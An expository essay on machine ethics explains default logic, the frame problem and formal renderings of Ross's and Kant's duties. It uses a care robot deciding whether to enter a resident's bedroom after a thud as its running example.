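# Default reasoning, the frame problem and the moral frame problem in robot ethics

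## What a machine needs in order to follow a moral rule

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that apply moral standards in choosing what to do. Computer ethics, an older field, deals mainly with what people do with their machines, while machine ethics asks how a driverless train or a hospital robot could take account of harm or consent when it selects an action. The field took shape in the mid-2000s. The AAAI, the main American association for artificial intelligence research, held a symposium on it in 2005, and a year later Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, described it as an emerging field. They argued that a machine needs its own way to assess its options, because hundreds of engineers may contribute to it and often none of them can predict how it will act in a new situation. They focused on how to get a machine to act as if it were a moral agent, and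 put aside the question of whether it could ever be a genuine one, with intentions and free will.

To follow even one moral rule, a machine must do much reasoning that is not specifically moral. Rules have exceptions that nobody listed, actions have side effects, and the facts that would settle a case often cannot be observed directly. Philosophers and computer scientists study these difficulties under the headings of non-monotonic reasoning, the frame problem, induction and abduction. Some philosophers have argued that one or another of these difficulties prevents us from building a morally competent machine.

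### The case for written rules

A machine can behave safely without containing any ethics. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, repeats the philosopher James Moor's distinction between "implicit" and "explicit" ethical agents. An aeroplane's autopilot is an implicit agent because its engineers designed it with passengers' safety in mind, but its software contains no moral premises. An explicit agent has moral premises in its program and uses them to make decisions. Written rules are the most direct way to build an explicit agent.

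Rules also suit computers. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) started from a rule-based moral theory because it generates duties, and rules are computationally tractable. A person can read a written rule before the machine goes into service and compare it afterwards with what the machine did. Engineers can also run a model checker, a program that tests exhaustively whether a system keeps to a given specification. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that this only helps if people already accept the specification as correct.

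The people who would live with such machines seem to want rules they can see. For *Rules for Robots*, Xi and Oehlberg (2026) worked with six adults aged 71 to 82 to design a privacy system for a home robot. All six said they wanted "total", "full" or "complete" control over the robot's privacy rules. One participant, Bill, proposed a built-in menu of rules that the owner could accept or switch off. Another, Don, wanted a grid showing who may learn what, and a log of what the robot had revealed and to whom. Six volunteers is a very small sample, but their requests are specific, and a designer would struggle to meet them with a system that contains no stated rules.

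The same sessions also showed problems with stated rules. Participants gave broad rules, such as Valerie's that the robot should not share what she does, where she goes or what she says. Exceptions came up in discussion. Don said he would not mind the robot calling somebody if he were on the floor after a heart attack, but he felt differently about it sharing a doctor's advice about his medication, though both count as health information. John, aged 82, doubted that anyone could check a set of rules in advance. He thought people find the omissions only when something fails, which might take years.

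### A thud behind a closed door

Suppose a care-home robot has a rule against entering a resident's bedroom without permission. The rule protects residents' privacy, and Sharkey and Sharkey, in *Granny and the robots*, count loss of privacy among six main ethical concerns about robots in the care of the elderly. One evening the robot hears a thud behind a resident's closed bedroom door, but it doesn't have permission to go in.

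The robot's microphone picks up a short, low noise. The resident may have fallen or dropped a heavy book, or the noise may have come from the floor above. These possibilities call for quite different responses, so the robot has to choose one explanation, or at least rank several, before it can apply its rules.

It also has to work out what each available action would change. It could open the door, knock, call out to the resident, fetch a nurse or wait. Opening the door lets in light and ends her privacy, and the door may hit her if she is lying just behind it. Opening the door does not change her name, the contents of her medicine cabinet or the day of the week. People take for granted that these and countless other things stay the same. A program that reasons in logic cannot infer this unless its designers supply a principle that allows it to, and finding that principle is the technical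 frame problem.

The robot also faces the moral frame problem, which is the problem of finding which features of a situation bear on an agent's duties. Suppose its records show that the resident takes blood-thinning medication, that she has a visitor this evening, that she was rearranging her shelves this afternoon and that her curtains are green. The medication makes a fall more dangerous. The visitor could help her, but would also make an intrusion more embarrassing. The rearranged shelves suggest a harmless source for the noise, and the color of the curtains is irrelevant. Checking every stored fact against every duty might take the robot all night, but checking only a fixed list would miss any relevant facts its designers had left off.

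Even if the robot has worked out that the woman has probably fallen and has identified the relevant facts, it still has to decide whether the rule has an exception here. Whoever wrote the rule presumably did not mean that an injured woman should lie on the floor until she was well enough to give permission, but they did not write down an exception, and it is not obvious what it would cover. It might apply only to a known fall or also to a suspected one, and it might require the robot to knock first. The exception may also have its own exceptions, for instance if the resident has told the staff that she falls often, gets up by herself and wants nobody coming in.

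All of this assumes that the robot has the rule. A manager may have typed it in, but someone must still define what counts as permission and decide whether permission to clean in the morning carries over to the evening. Or the robot may have had to infer the rule from records of how carers behaved and how residents reacted, which raises the question of what justifies generalizing from those cases to a new one.

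The robot cannot do these jobs in a fixed order, because they depend on one another. Which facts matter depends on what the thud was, and how hard the robot should try to find out depends on what is at stake if it guesses wrong. If an engineer worked only on the moral rule and left perception and prediction to colleagues, the rule's verdict would still be no better than the description of the situation supplied by the other parts of the system.

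### Deduction, induction and abduction

The robot's reasoning mixes three kinds of inference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) separates by what supports the conclusion.

- Deduction: the robot may enter no bedroom without permission, this is a bedroom and it has no permission, so it may not enter. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true.
- Induction: residents have objected nearly every time a carer walked in unannounced, so residents in general object to it. The support comes from observed frequencies.
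- Abduction: there was a thud, and a fall would explain it better than anything else the robot can come up with, so she has fallen. The support comes from how well the conclusion, if true, would explain the evidence.

The line between induction and abduction is not sharp. Someone who has seen many grey elephants and no others may conclude that all elephants are grey, either from the count alone or because this would best explain the count. By the encyclopedia's definition, the second inference is abduction, even though it uses the same data. Some philosophers treat induction as a special type of abduction.

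For a robot, the more important distinction is between deduction and the other two. Inductive and abductive conclusions go beyond what their premises contain, so a reasoner can have excellent grounds for one and still be wrong. New information can also undermine them without showing that any premise was false. If the robot infers from a thud that the resident has fallen, and then hears her cheerfully complaining about the suitcase she has dropped, it should withdraw its conclusion. There was still a thud, but a fall is no longer the best explanation of it.

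### Monotonicity

Deduction in classical logic does not allow this kind of withdrawal. The property responsible is monotonicity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) states roughly as follows, with Σ and Σ′ for sets of premises, φ for a conclusion and ⊢ for "have as a consequence":

If Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ.

In words, whatever follows from some premises still follows when you add more. Applied to the robot, the premises are:

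1. If a room is a resident's bedroom and the robot has no permission to enter it, the robot must not enter it.
2. This room is a resident's bedroom.
3. The robot has no permission to enter this room.

It follows that the robot must not enter. Now add a fourth premise:

4. The resident has fallen and cannot get up.

It still follows that the robot must not enter, because the proof used only the first three premises and all three are still there. In classical logic, a conclusion follows when it holds in every possible situation in which the premises hold. Another premise can rule out some of those situations but cannot add new ones, so the conclusion still holds in all that remain.

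Giving the robot a second rule, that it must enter when a resident has fallen, does not solve the problem, because monotonicity prevents the new rule from overriding the first. When a resident has fallen, the robot derives both that it must enter and that it must not. If its premises also include the reasonable principle that no action is both required and forbidden, they are now inconsistent, and classical logic allows it to derive any conclusion from them, including conclusions unrelated to either rule.

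The other repair is to write the exception into the rule: do not enter without permission unless the resident has fallen. This is logically sound but creates two problems. First, as Tolmeijer and colleagues describe, if a machine is to follow its rules strictly, designers must amend the rule for every exception, which makes it extremely long. Besides falls, the rule would have to cover fires, gas leaks, intruders and residents who can no longer speak. Second, the prohibition now follows only if the robot can establish that the resident has not fallen. On a quiet night with the door shut, the robot cannot establish this, so it can no longer derive that it should stay out. Each further exception adds another fact the robot must prove before it can apply the rule.

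The designer wants a robot that concludes "do not enter" as long as nothing suggests an exception, and withdraws that conclusion when something does. Reasoning is called non-monotonic when a new fact can make you withdraw a conclusion. People reason this way constantly. For example, you might see wet streets and infer that it has rained, then withdraw that conclusion when you remember that the streets are cleaned today and notice that the roofs are dry. The care robot needs to reason this way both about what happened behind the door and about what it ought to do. Default logic, one of several formal systems that computer scientists have built for this kind of reasoning, lets a designer write a rule that applies unless something in the case defeats it.

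### Top-down and bottom-up designs

The type of design determines how much of this a designer has to write out. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial morality*, introduced the division that most of the field still uses. In a top-down design, the designer translates stated moral principles into software. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns how to act from examples or feedback. Hybrids combine the two. In the care home, a top-down designer writes the bedroom rule, while a bottom-up designer collects records of a few thousand occasions on which carers did or did not go in, labels each as acceptable or not, and trains the robot on them.

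Tolmeijer and colleagues applied the division to 48 machines, some working and others only specified in enough detail to build. Most were top-down, and a little under a quarter were hybrids. The count dates from 2020, before large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, came into general use. It therefore covers the field's first fifteen years and is of little use for judging the systems people use now.

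A top-down machine acts on guidelines fixed in advance, which makes its behaviour predictable. But people rarely state their moral knowledge in enough detail for concrete cases, and a programmer who fills the gaps when translating it into rules may lose or distort something. A bottom-up machine needs no one to spell out the exceptions, provided the examples contain them, but it may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those in its training data. Two of Xi and Oehlberg's participants, Bill and Karen, gave the example of a robot that overhears its owner telling a close friend something private and infers that the information is fine to share, when it was fine to share only with certain friends. Don was more welcoming of a robot that learns, because "I can't think of everything", but he too wanted to approve each new rule before the robot applied it.

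In *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, Ramanayake and Nallur find shortcomings in both approaches, written rules and learning from examples, for elder-care robots. With either one, the robot still has to explain the thud and predict what the door will do. The choice mostly affects whether the trouble with exceptions appears in a rule that is too simple or in a set of examples that happened to include no falls.

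### How the obstacles reached machine ethics

The idea of giving robots moral rules goes back at least to the three laws in Isaac Asimov's 1950 story collection *I, Robot*, and computer scientists had been working on non-monotonic logics since the late 1970s. Researchers connected the two in the mid-2000s. In 2006, Allen and colleagues observed that engineers might treat ethics as one more set of constraints on a program, either hard ones that it never violates or soft ones that it may stretch in pursuit of other goals. They called the likely result "bounded morality", in which the machine behaves inoffensively as long as each situation fits the constraints its designers predicted. For example, a designer who thinks only of privacy when writing a rule about closed doors has not allowed for a thud behind one.

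Powers addressed the logic directly in the same issue of the same journal. He considered three views of how a machine could apply the first formulation of Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which says to act only on a maxim you could will to be a universal law. On the first view, the machine checks only for consistency and deduces actions directly from the facts. In a related paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics*, he worried that such a test might forbid nothing except obviously contradictory maxims, and added that inference in a rule-based moral system may turn out to be non-monotonic. The second view accepts that possibility and draws on non-monotonic logic and research on commonsense reasoning. A care robot built this way could treat "do not enter" as binding on an ordinary evening but drop the rule when it had reason to think that someone was hurt. The third view treats moral deliberation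 as something like belief revision, in which a reasoner adjusts its commitments to keep them coherent.

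## How a rule with exceptions is written in logic

Powers turned to non-monotonic logics, which exist because nearly every useful rule has exceptions and classical logic has no good way to represent them. In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, for example, the rule that you should return what you have borrowed fails when a friend lends you a weapon and then goes mad. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, take this as typical of norms, which in their view hold by default but can be defeated by a change in circumstances.

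A designer who dreads an endless list of exceptions might try to cover them all with one word:

∀x ((bedroom(x) ∧ ¬permission(x) ∧ ¬abnormal(x)) ⊃ ¬enter(x))

In words, the robot does not enter a bedroom without permission unless something about the case is abnormal. This condition has the same two problems as a written-out list of exceptions. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007) discuss the rule that university professors teach unless something about them is abnormal. They doubt that anyone could fully define "abnormal". Also, if all you know about Professor Jones is that she is a professor, you cannot rule out that she is a department chair, who would not teach.

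### Reiter's default rules

In 1972 Erik Sandewall proposed rules of the form "A and Unless B ⇒ C", which let a program infer C once it has inferred A, provided it cannot infer B. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, built a full logic around rules of this kind, and it appeared as a journal article in 1980. He regarded conclusions reached by default as beliefs that later observations may modify or reject. A default rule has three parts:

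A : B₁, …, Bₙ / C

A is the prerequisite, the Bs are the justifications and C is the conclusion. The reasoner may conclude C if it has established A and if each B is consistent with everything it accepts, meaning that it cannot derive the negation of any of them. The robot's privacy rule becomes:

no permission : ¬enter / ¬enter

If the robot has no permission, and nothing it accepts implies "enter", it concludes "¬enter". Here "enter" describes what the robot does, and a conclusion drawn from a moral default is about what the robot ought to do.

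Logicians call a default normal when, as here, its only justification is its own conclusion. Designers can write the law of inertia, the assumption that a fact persists through an action unless there is reason to think otherwise, in the same form. A justification can also contain more than the conclusion:

suspected fall : enter ∧ ¬says she is fine / enter

This puts an exception inside the rule, as the old list did, but the robot no longer has to prove that the exception is absent. If the designer forgets an exception, the robot may still act wrongly.

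The robot's belief that it has no permission usually rests on a default too. Its database lists the permissions residents have given, and the robot treats any unlisted permission as not given. Reiter called this the closed-world assumption. It suits a complete list of definite facts, but Brewka and colleagues show how it can go wrong. Suppose a nurse records that one of two sisters has given permission, without noting which. Neither sister's permission follows from the database, so the robot concludes that neither agreed, which contradicts the nurse's record. If the designer writes the assumption as a separate default for each sister, the robot gets two possible sets of beliefs, each consistent, with a different sister agreeing in each.

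### Extensions

A default theory consists of a set W of facts, which the reasoner treats as certain, and a set D of defaults. Applying D to W is circular, because whether a default applies depends on what the reasoner accepts, which in turn depends on which defaults have applied. An extension is a coherent set of conclusions that follows from W and exactly those defaults that apply when the reasoner accepts that set.

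Brewka and colleagues begin with three requirements for an extension. It must contain W and everything that follows from its own contents in classical logic. If it contains a default's prerequisite and is consistent with the default's justifications, it must also contain the default's conclusion. A set can meet these requirements and still contain unsupported beliefs. For example, suppose a theory has no facts and only the default ⊤ : a / b, where ⊤ is always true. The set of consequences of ¬a meets all three requirements, since ¬a blocks the default, but the theory gives no reason to believe ¬a.

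Reiter's definition excludes such sets by starting from a guess, S, at the final set of beliefs. The reasoner uses S only to test justifications, and has to derive everything else from the facts. For any S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set U such that:

1. U contains W.
2. U contains everything that follows from U in classical logic.
3. If A : B₁, …, Bₙ / C is in D, A follows from U, and no ¬Bᵢ follows from S, then C is in U.

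A set E is an extension exactly when E = Γ(E), that is, when E is a fixed point of Γ.

To compute Γ(S), write Cn(X) for the classical consequences of X, start with E₀ = W, and repeat this step:

Eᵢ₊₁ = Cn(Eᵢ) ∪ {C : D contains a default A : B₁, …, Bₙ / C such that A follows from Eᵢ and no ¬Bⱼ follows from S}

Γ(S) is the union of all the stages. Now give the robot two defaults:

- Privacy: no permission : ¬enter / ¬enter
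- Help: suspected fall : enter / enter

On a quiet evening, W contains only "no permission". The simplest guess is S = Cn({no permission}), which adds only the logical consequences of W. E₀ contains the privacy default's prerequisite, and "enter" does not follow from S, so E₁ contains ¬enter. The robot does not suspect a fall, so the help default adds nothing. Γ(S) therefore contains ¬enter but S does not, so S is not an extension.

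The next guess is S = Cn({no permission, ¬enter}). The same steps lead to exactly this set, so it is an extension. The guess that the robot enters blocks the privacy default, but then nothing yields "enter", so it is not an extension. The contradictory guess, with both conclusions, fails in the same way. The theory therefore has one extension, in which the robot stays out.

After the thud, W also contains "suspected fall", which is inferred from the noise by abduction. Every extension consists of the consequences of W together with the conclusions of some of the defaults, so there are four candidates to check.

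| Guess adds to W | Defaults that apply | Γ adds to W | Extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | privacy and help | ¬enter and enter | no |
| ¬enter | privacy | ¬enter | yes |
| enter | help | enter | yes |
| ¬enter and enter | neither | nothing | no |

The theory now has two extensions, each a consistent set of conclusions. In classical logic, the two rules would have produced a contradiction, from which anything follows. A theory made up of normal defaults always has at least one extension, but other theories may have none, such as one whose only default is ⊤ : ¬a / a. If a proposed extension lacks a, the default applies and adds it; if the proposed extension contains a, the default is blocked and nothing supports a.

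### Cautious and bold reasoning

A cautious reasoner accepts only what every extension contains, and a bold one accepts whatever at least one extension contains. Researchers usually call these sceptical and credulous reasoning. In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, John Horty also considers picking one extension arbitrarily. Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, has done much of the work connecting default logic with ethics.

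The textbook example of conflicting defaults is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, a cautious reasoner suspends judgement about Nixon. That is reasonable for a belief, but a robot at a door cannot suspend action in the same way. Cautious reasoning supports neither "enter" nor "¬enter", but a robot that waits in the corridor for a conclusion does what the privacy default requires, so caution settles the conflict in favour of privacy and may leave an injured woman without help.

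Bold reasoning about beliefs would make Nixon both a pacifist and not one, which Horty calls "crazy". He is more sympathetic to bold reasoning about obligations, where the conclusion that the robot ought to enter and also ought to stay out is a fair description of a conflict. Piazza and Sabatini go further and argue that reasoning about norms has to be bold, because a sceptic would discard viable obligations too early. That is a good reason to use bold reasoning to list the robot's obligations, but the robot cannot obey both, so the list does not settle what it should do.

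Cautious reasoning is still useful at the door, because it finds actions that both extensions support. If a third default requires the robot to alert a nurse after a suspected fall, that action belongs to both extensions, since it conflicts with neither entering nor staying out. The robot can therefore alert the nurse at once.

Agreement between extensions can also mislead. In one of Horty's examples, a man should put down a deposit on a yacht only if he will inherit at least half a million dollars, and each of his parents has that much to leave. His brother says that their mother is leaving him her money and their father is not. His sister says the reverse. He inherits in both extensions, but each extension relies on one sibling's testimony, which the other sibling contradicts, and both siblings could be wrong.

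The same question would arise if one of the robot's sensors placed a fall beside the bed and another placed it in the bathroom. Both extensions would contain a fall, but the readings that support it would conflict. In other cases the shared conclusion seems sound. For example, someone born in Holland with a Norwegian name is probably Dutch or Norwegian, and probably skates in either case. Horty leaves open how to tell when a shared conclusion is sound.

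### Ranking the rules

Most people would want the robot to go in if it had reason to suspect a fall and nobody answered, so the designer needs a way to rank help above privacy. Horty writes a normal default as X → Y and adds an ordering, in which δ < δ′ means that δ′ is the stronger default. A reasoner adopts some subset S of the defaults, called a scenario. Relative to S, a default is:

- triggered, if its premise follows from W and the conclusions of S;
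- conflicted, if the negation of its conclusion follows from W and the conclusions of S;
- defeated, if some stronger triggered default has a conclusion that contradicts its own;
- binding, if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it. A further condition keeps a default such as A → A from supporting itself. The extension then consists of everything that follows from W and the conclusions of the scenario's defaults.

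When help has priority over privacy (privacy < help), only one extension remains, and in it the robot enters. Relative to the scenario {help}, both defaults are triggered, but privacy is conflicted and defeated. Only help is binding, so the scenario is stable. Relative to {privacy}, help is conflicted, and privacy is defeated because the stronger default, help, is also triggered and contradicts it. Neither default is binding, so this scenario is not stable.

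Horty lists specificity, reliability, authority and the agent's own reasoning as sources of priority between rules. Specificity explains why the rule that penguins do not fly takes priority over the rule that birds fly, since every penguin is a bird. It cannot settle the robot's case, because neither a suspected fall nor a bedroom the robot has no permission to enter is a special case of the other. A designer could make the rule to help more specific by changing its premise to "suspected fall in a bedroom the robot has no permission to enter", but the designer would then be making the moral decision by choosing the premise.

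A fixed ranking may also be too rigid, so Horty allows a default to have as its conclusion that one default outranks another. The care home's manual might rank help above privacy, while a resident's signed care plan ranks privacy above help. A third default could rank the care plan above the manual. The resulting scenario contains the privacy default, the care plan's ranking and the default that favours the care plan, so the robot stays out. Both *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adopt Horty's theory for artificial agents.

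### When the resident calls out

Now suppose the robot is about to go in when the resident calls out that she is fine. Her words may stop the thud from being a reason for going in, even if they are not a stronger reason for staying out. Philosophers call a fact that works this way an undercutting defeater. Horty's example is a drug that makes everything look red. Once you have taken it, an object's red appearance is no evidence of its color.

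He represents undercutting with a predicate, Out, and changes the definition of triggering so that a default δ cannot be triggered once Out(δ) follows. The designer adds a default:

- Reassurance: says she is fine → Out(help)

Relative to the scenario {privacy, reassurance}, the help default is excluded, so it is not triggered and cannot defeat anything. Privacy and reassurance are both binding, so the robot stays out, even though help still ranks above privacy (privacy < help) and "suspected fall" is still in W.

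A defeater can itself be defeated. Suppose the resident's notes record that, since her stroke, she says she is fine whatever has happened to her. A further default leads from this note to Out(reassurance). This restores the help default, which again defeats privacy, so the robot enters.

Some philosophers think of undercutting as an extreme loss of weight, and Horty once modelled it as a fall in priority below a threshold. He points out that on this view, if a default is excluded, so is every weaker one. That suits some cases but not a chain of command. If a colonel tells a soldier to ignore the major's order, a captain's contrary order still applies, although the captain ranks below the major. Similarly, when the resident says she is fine, the care robot should drop the help default but keep the weaker privacy default. If it dropped both, it would have no reason to stay out of her room.

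### Moral conflict and Ross's duties

Standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, rules out moral dilemmas. If the robot ought to enter and ought not to enter, then it ought to both enter and not enter, which is impossible. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected to this in 1973 but only sketched an alternative. In 1994 Horty argued that non-monotonic logic could supply one. He treated each obligation as a default and held that something ought to be done if it belongs to some extension, so two obligations can conflict without producing an impossible one. Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) develops this approach into a general theory of reasons, in which a reason is the premise of a triggered default. The suspected fall is therefore the robot's reason for going in.

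This is close to the moral theory of W. D. Ross. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, asked whether right acts share any general character that makes them right, and decided that no single principle makes them all right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists his five basic duties, which he called prima facie duties: to keep promises, to repair wrongs one has done, to return services, to promote the general good, and not to harm others. Each gives a reason for or against an act, and what one ought to do depends on how these reasons balance. A promise is still a reason to do what one promised, even when other reasons outweigh it.

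Horty's definitions preserve this feature. When the robot enters after a suspected fall, the privacy default is defeated but still triggered, so a log could record that the robot had a reason to stay out but a stronger reason to enter. When the resident says she is fine, the help default is not triggered, so the log would show no outweighed duty to help. That seems right if she really is fine.

Ranked defaults fit Ross's account of the weight of duties less well. Suppose the home has promised its residents privacy. Ross thought that promises generally weigh more than promoting the general good, but that a large enough benefit can justify breaking one. So the robot should enter a resident's room to find a woman with a broken hip, but not to deliver the post an hour sooner. No single ranking of "keep promises" and "do good" gives both results. The designer has to split the duty to do good into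 separate defaults for small and large benefits, or write further defaults that change the ranking with the stakes.

The definition of defeat above also makes it awkward to add up reasons. Only a single stronger default can defeat a default, so several weaker reasons never combine to defeat a strong one. A thud, a missed meal and an unanswered knock might each be too weak to justify entry, although together they would alarm any carer. To get this right, the designer must write a separate default for the combination.

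### Two other ways to write the rule

Circumscription, which John McCarthy published in 1980, uses the "abnormal" predicate and keeps the rules in classical logic. To draw a conclusion, the reasoner considers only the minimal situations, those with as little abnormality as possible, rather than every situation in which the premises hold. Suppose the privacy rule holds unless the case is abnormal in respect 1, and the help rule holds unless it is abnormal in respect 2. On a quiet evening nothing forces any abnormality, so the robot stays out. After a suspected fall, at least one of the rules must have an exception. In one minimal situation the exception is to the privacy rule and the robot enters, and in the other it is to the help rule and the robot stays out. The reasoner accepts only what holds in all minimal situations, which makes circumscription cautious. A designer can rank the rules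 by telling the reasoner to minimize exceptions to the help rule first, and the robot then enters.

Answer set programming turns much the same idea into a programming language. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz gave its basic definition in 1988, for logic programs in which "not p" means that the program cannot derive p. The robot's two rules would be written as "do not enter if there is no permission and 'enter' cannot be derived" and "enter if there is a suspected fall and 'do not enter' cannot be derived". A program called a solver searches for answer sets, which correspond to extensions, and here it finds two. The designer can add a constraint that rules one of them out, or have the solver find the best answer set under a ranking. These programs correspond to a restricted form of default logic, and efficient solvers have existed since the 1990s. *Nonmonotonic Logic* (Straßer, 2025)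 cites a 2001 decision-support system for the Space Shuttle written in a language of this family.

### The cost of computing an extension

With two defaults, the robot had four guesses to check. With n defaults there can be 2ⁿ guesses, which is about a million for 20 defaults and over a quadrillion for 50. In practice, good algorithms avoid checking most of them, but complexity theory suggests that probably no method is fast in every case.

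Georg Gottlob classified the complexity of the main problems in 1992 for propositional default logic, which has no variables or quantifiers. Deciding whether a theory has an extension, or whether some extension contains a given conclusion, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Deciding whether every extension contains the conclusion is Π₂ᵖ-complete. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class. NP consists of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Σ₂ᵖ consists of problems for which a computer could quickly check a proposed solution if it also had instant answers to NP questions, and Π₂ᵖ consists of the same problems with yes and no exchanged.

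The difficulty has two sources. The reasoner must find the right set of defaults among many candidates, and to check each candidate it must solve problems in classical logic that are already hard. Brewka and colleagues note that a perfect, instantaneous theorem prover would remove only the second source. Finding the right set would still be as hard as an NP-complete problem. Answer set programming is about one level easier for programs without variables or disjunctions, because deciding whether one has an answer set is NP-complete.

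In the worst case, the program of a robot with many duties has to examine all its defaults to answer a question about one door, because an extension must satisfy every default at once. A badly written default about laundry could leave the whole theory without an extension, and the robot would then reach no conclusion about the door. This cannot happen if all the defaults are normal, because adding a normal default may enlarge an existing extension but never destroys it. Ranking the defaults can bring the problem back, and Horty gives a theory of two ranked defaults that has no extension.

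Rules about all residents or all rooms need variables and quantifiers, so they require first-order logic. Classical first-order logic is semi-decidable, which means that a systematic search will eventually find a proof if a conclusion follows from the premises, but may run forever if it does not. To apply a default, a reasoner has to establish that the negation of its justification does not follow, and no general procedure can always confirm that. First-order default logic is therefore not even semi-decidable, as Brewka and colleagues explain. A conclusion may belong to an extension even though no algorithm can establish that it does. If a care home has a fixed list of residents and rooms, the designer can avoid this problem by replacing each general rule with one copy per resident and room, but this produces many more defaults.

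### Who supplies the defaults and priorities

These calculations take W, D and the ranking as inputs, and the logic does not determine them. Two care homes can run the same program on the same facts and correctly compute opposite answers because one ranks privacy above help and the other does the reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross held that we rely on principles in deciding what to do but do not deduce the decision from them. A designer who fixes the ranking in advance has to judge which principle should take priority before knowing the details of the case.

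The residents could supply some of the rankings, as several of Xi and Oehlberg's participants wanted to do for privacy. But 50 defaults make 1,225 pairs, and somebody has to find the minority that can conflict. Horty's defaults about priorities reduce the work, because one default can favour the care plan over the manual wherever the two conflict. Somebody must still decide whether the care plan should take priority, and whether it still should if the resident signed it before her stroke.

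## Moral reasoning programs built on default rules

Since the mid-2000s, researchers have designed several systems that reason about moral or legal duties, most of them using rules with exceptions. The test cases range from lying to a murderer to a robot arm pushing a cube across a grid. Any such system will give the answers its designers prepared it to give, so it is more informative to change a case in a way they did not plan for and work out what the same rules then imply.

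### Kant's test as a procedure

Powers made the earliest of these proposals. He wanted a machine that exhibits a "simulacrum" of ethical deliberation, and remarked that many humans may do no better. He considered three views of the categorical imperative, the first of which requires only consistency. The machine takes a maxim of the form "I will do this action for that purpose", supposes that everyone acts on it, and looks for a contradiction. Powers worried in *Deontological Machine Ethics* that this test may forbid very little. For example, "I will enter any bedroom in order to dust it" contains no contradiction, even if every robot does the same. He considered strengthening the test with subsidiary maxims and supporting rules.

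Supporting rules have exceptions, which is a reason to move to his second view, which uses defaults. The machine then has to choose between rival extensions. On his third view, belief revision, the outcome depends on the commitments the machine starts with. For example, a robot whose existing commitments all favoured surveillance could coherently reject a rule about privacy.

Powers only sketched all three. Bentzen and Lindner (2017), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, pointed out that he gave no details of a formalization and no program. They wrote a program, but for a different formula of Kant's, which forbids treating anyone merely as a means. The modeller enters the available actions, their causes and effects, the goal of each action, and whom each action or effect benefits or harms. The program classifies an action as permissible if everyone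 the action uses as a means is also one of its ends. A person is an end of the action if some goal benefits them and none harms them.

"Means" has two readings in the program. On the narrow reading, an action uses you as a means if something that affects you helps bring about the goal, while on the broad one, it does so if any direct consequence of the action affects you. In the trolley problem, an agent can divert a tram from five people onto a track where it will kill one. The narrow reading permits this and the broad one forbids it. Bentzen and Lindner leave the choice of reading to the modeller.

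Their system contains no default rules, yet it handles part of the bedroom case without a written exception such as "unless she has fallen". Entering harms the resident's privacy whatever the robot's goal. The robot may still go in to get help for her, because she is then also an end of the action, but it may not go in just to fetch a mop, because then she is not. However, the definition does not include consent, so the robot could also enter despite her explicit refusal as long as its goal was good for her.

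### The universal law in 2026

Bentzen and Lindner regarded Kant's first formula, the one Powers had discussed, as an open problem. Olson's *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) offers a logic for it. Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant had in mind, and Olson adopts a practical reading, on which a maxim fails if its action would stop being an effective means to its purpose once everyone acted on the maxim. The logic has operators for doing an action, causing a result, willing a result, and doing something for a purpose. In this logic, anyone who acts for a purpose must take the action to be a cause of it. Nobody can will both a thing and its opposite, and anyone who wills something also wills what follows from it.

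Write Γ for the background facts, M for agent a's maxim, UL(M) for its universal version and ⊥ for a contradiction. The central rule is:

Perm(M) ⇔ Γ, Wills(a, UL(M)) ∧ Wills(a, M) ⊬ ⊥

In words, acting on a maxim is permissible exactly when no contradiction follows from willing the maxim and its universal version together. Olson works through three cases, each with an agent called Karli. In the first she wants money to travel and considers a false promise to repay her friend Jan. To universalize the maxim, the logic replaces the names with variables, so that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. Olson then supplies three facts:

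1. Somebody else wants travel money.
2. A promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it.
3. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

In the universalized world, the other person who wants money makes a false promise. Nobody then believes promises, so promising does not bring in money. This contradicts Karli's maxim, which presupposes that it does.

In the second case, Karli plans to murder a rival candidate for a job. The proof needs two facts: murder secures the job only if nobody murders you, and somebody else wants to get the job instead of her. In the third, she resolves never to help anyone, to have time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so in the universalized world nobody helps anybody. But no one can survive without some help, and Karli has to be alive to will anything. This yields the looser duty to help some people at some time.

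The test evaluates purposes as well as actions, so it can produce exceptions that a list of prohibitions would have to state, such as an exception for surgeons in a rule against causing harm. Cutting Jan with a knife to get her job fails the test. Cutting her in surgery, with her consent and to save her life, passes because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon did it.

The background facts are less secure. Fact 3 is a universal statement, so a single false promise anywhere destroys all belief in promises. If we add to Γ that somebody has made one, then nobody believes promises, promising brings in no money, and the same steps forbid Karli from making an *honest* promise to repay. Olson, citing Powers, acknowledges that promising survives occasional defeats and that "all" and "some" cannot express this. Olson plans to add quantifiers for "few" and "most". Another remedy would be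 a default that people normally believe promises, which would use Powers's second view to repair the first.

Somebody must also supply the maxim. Olson gives the example of a murderer who describes the deed as destroying a collection of cells, which is true and might pass the test. Philosophers have argued that choosing the right description already takes moral judgment, so Olson accepts that the logic may reduce the need for human moral intuition without removing it. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, proposes that transformer models, the neural networks behind today's language models, could form maxims that take account of the morally salient facts. In that design, the thud affects the result only if the network includes it in the maxim before the logic runs.

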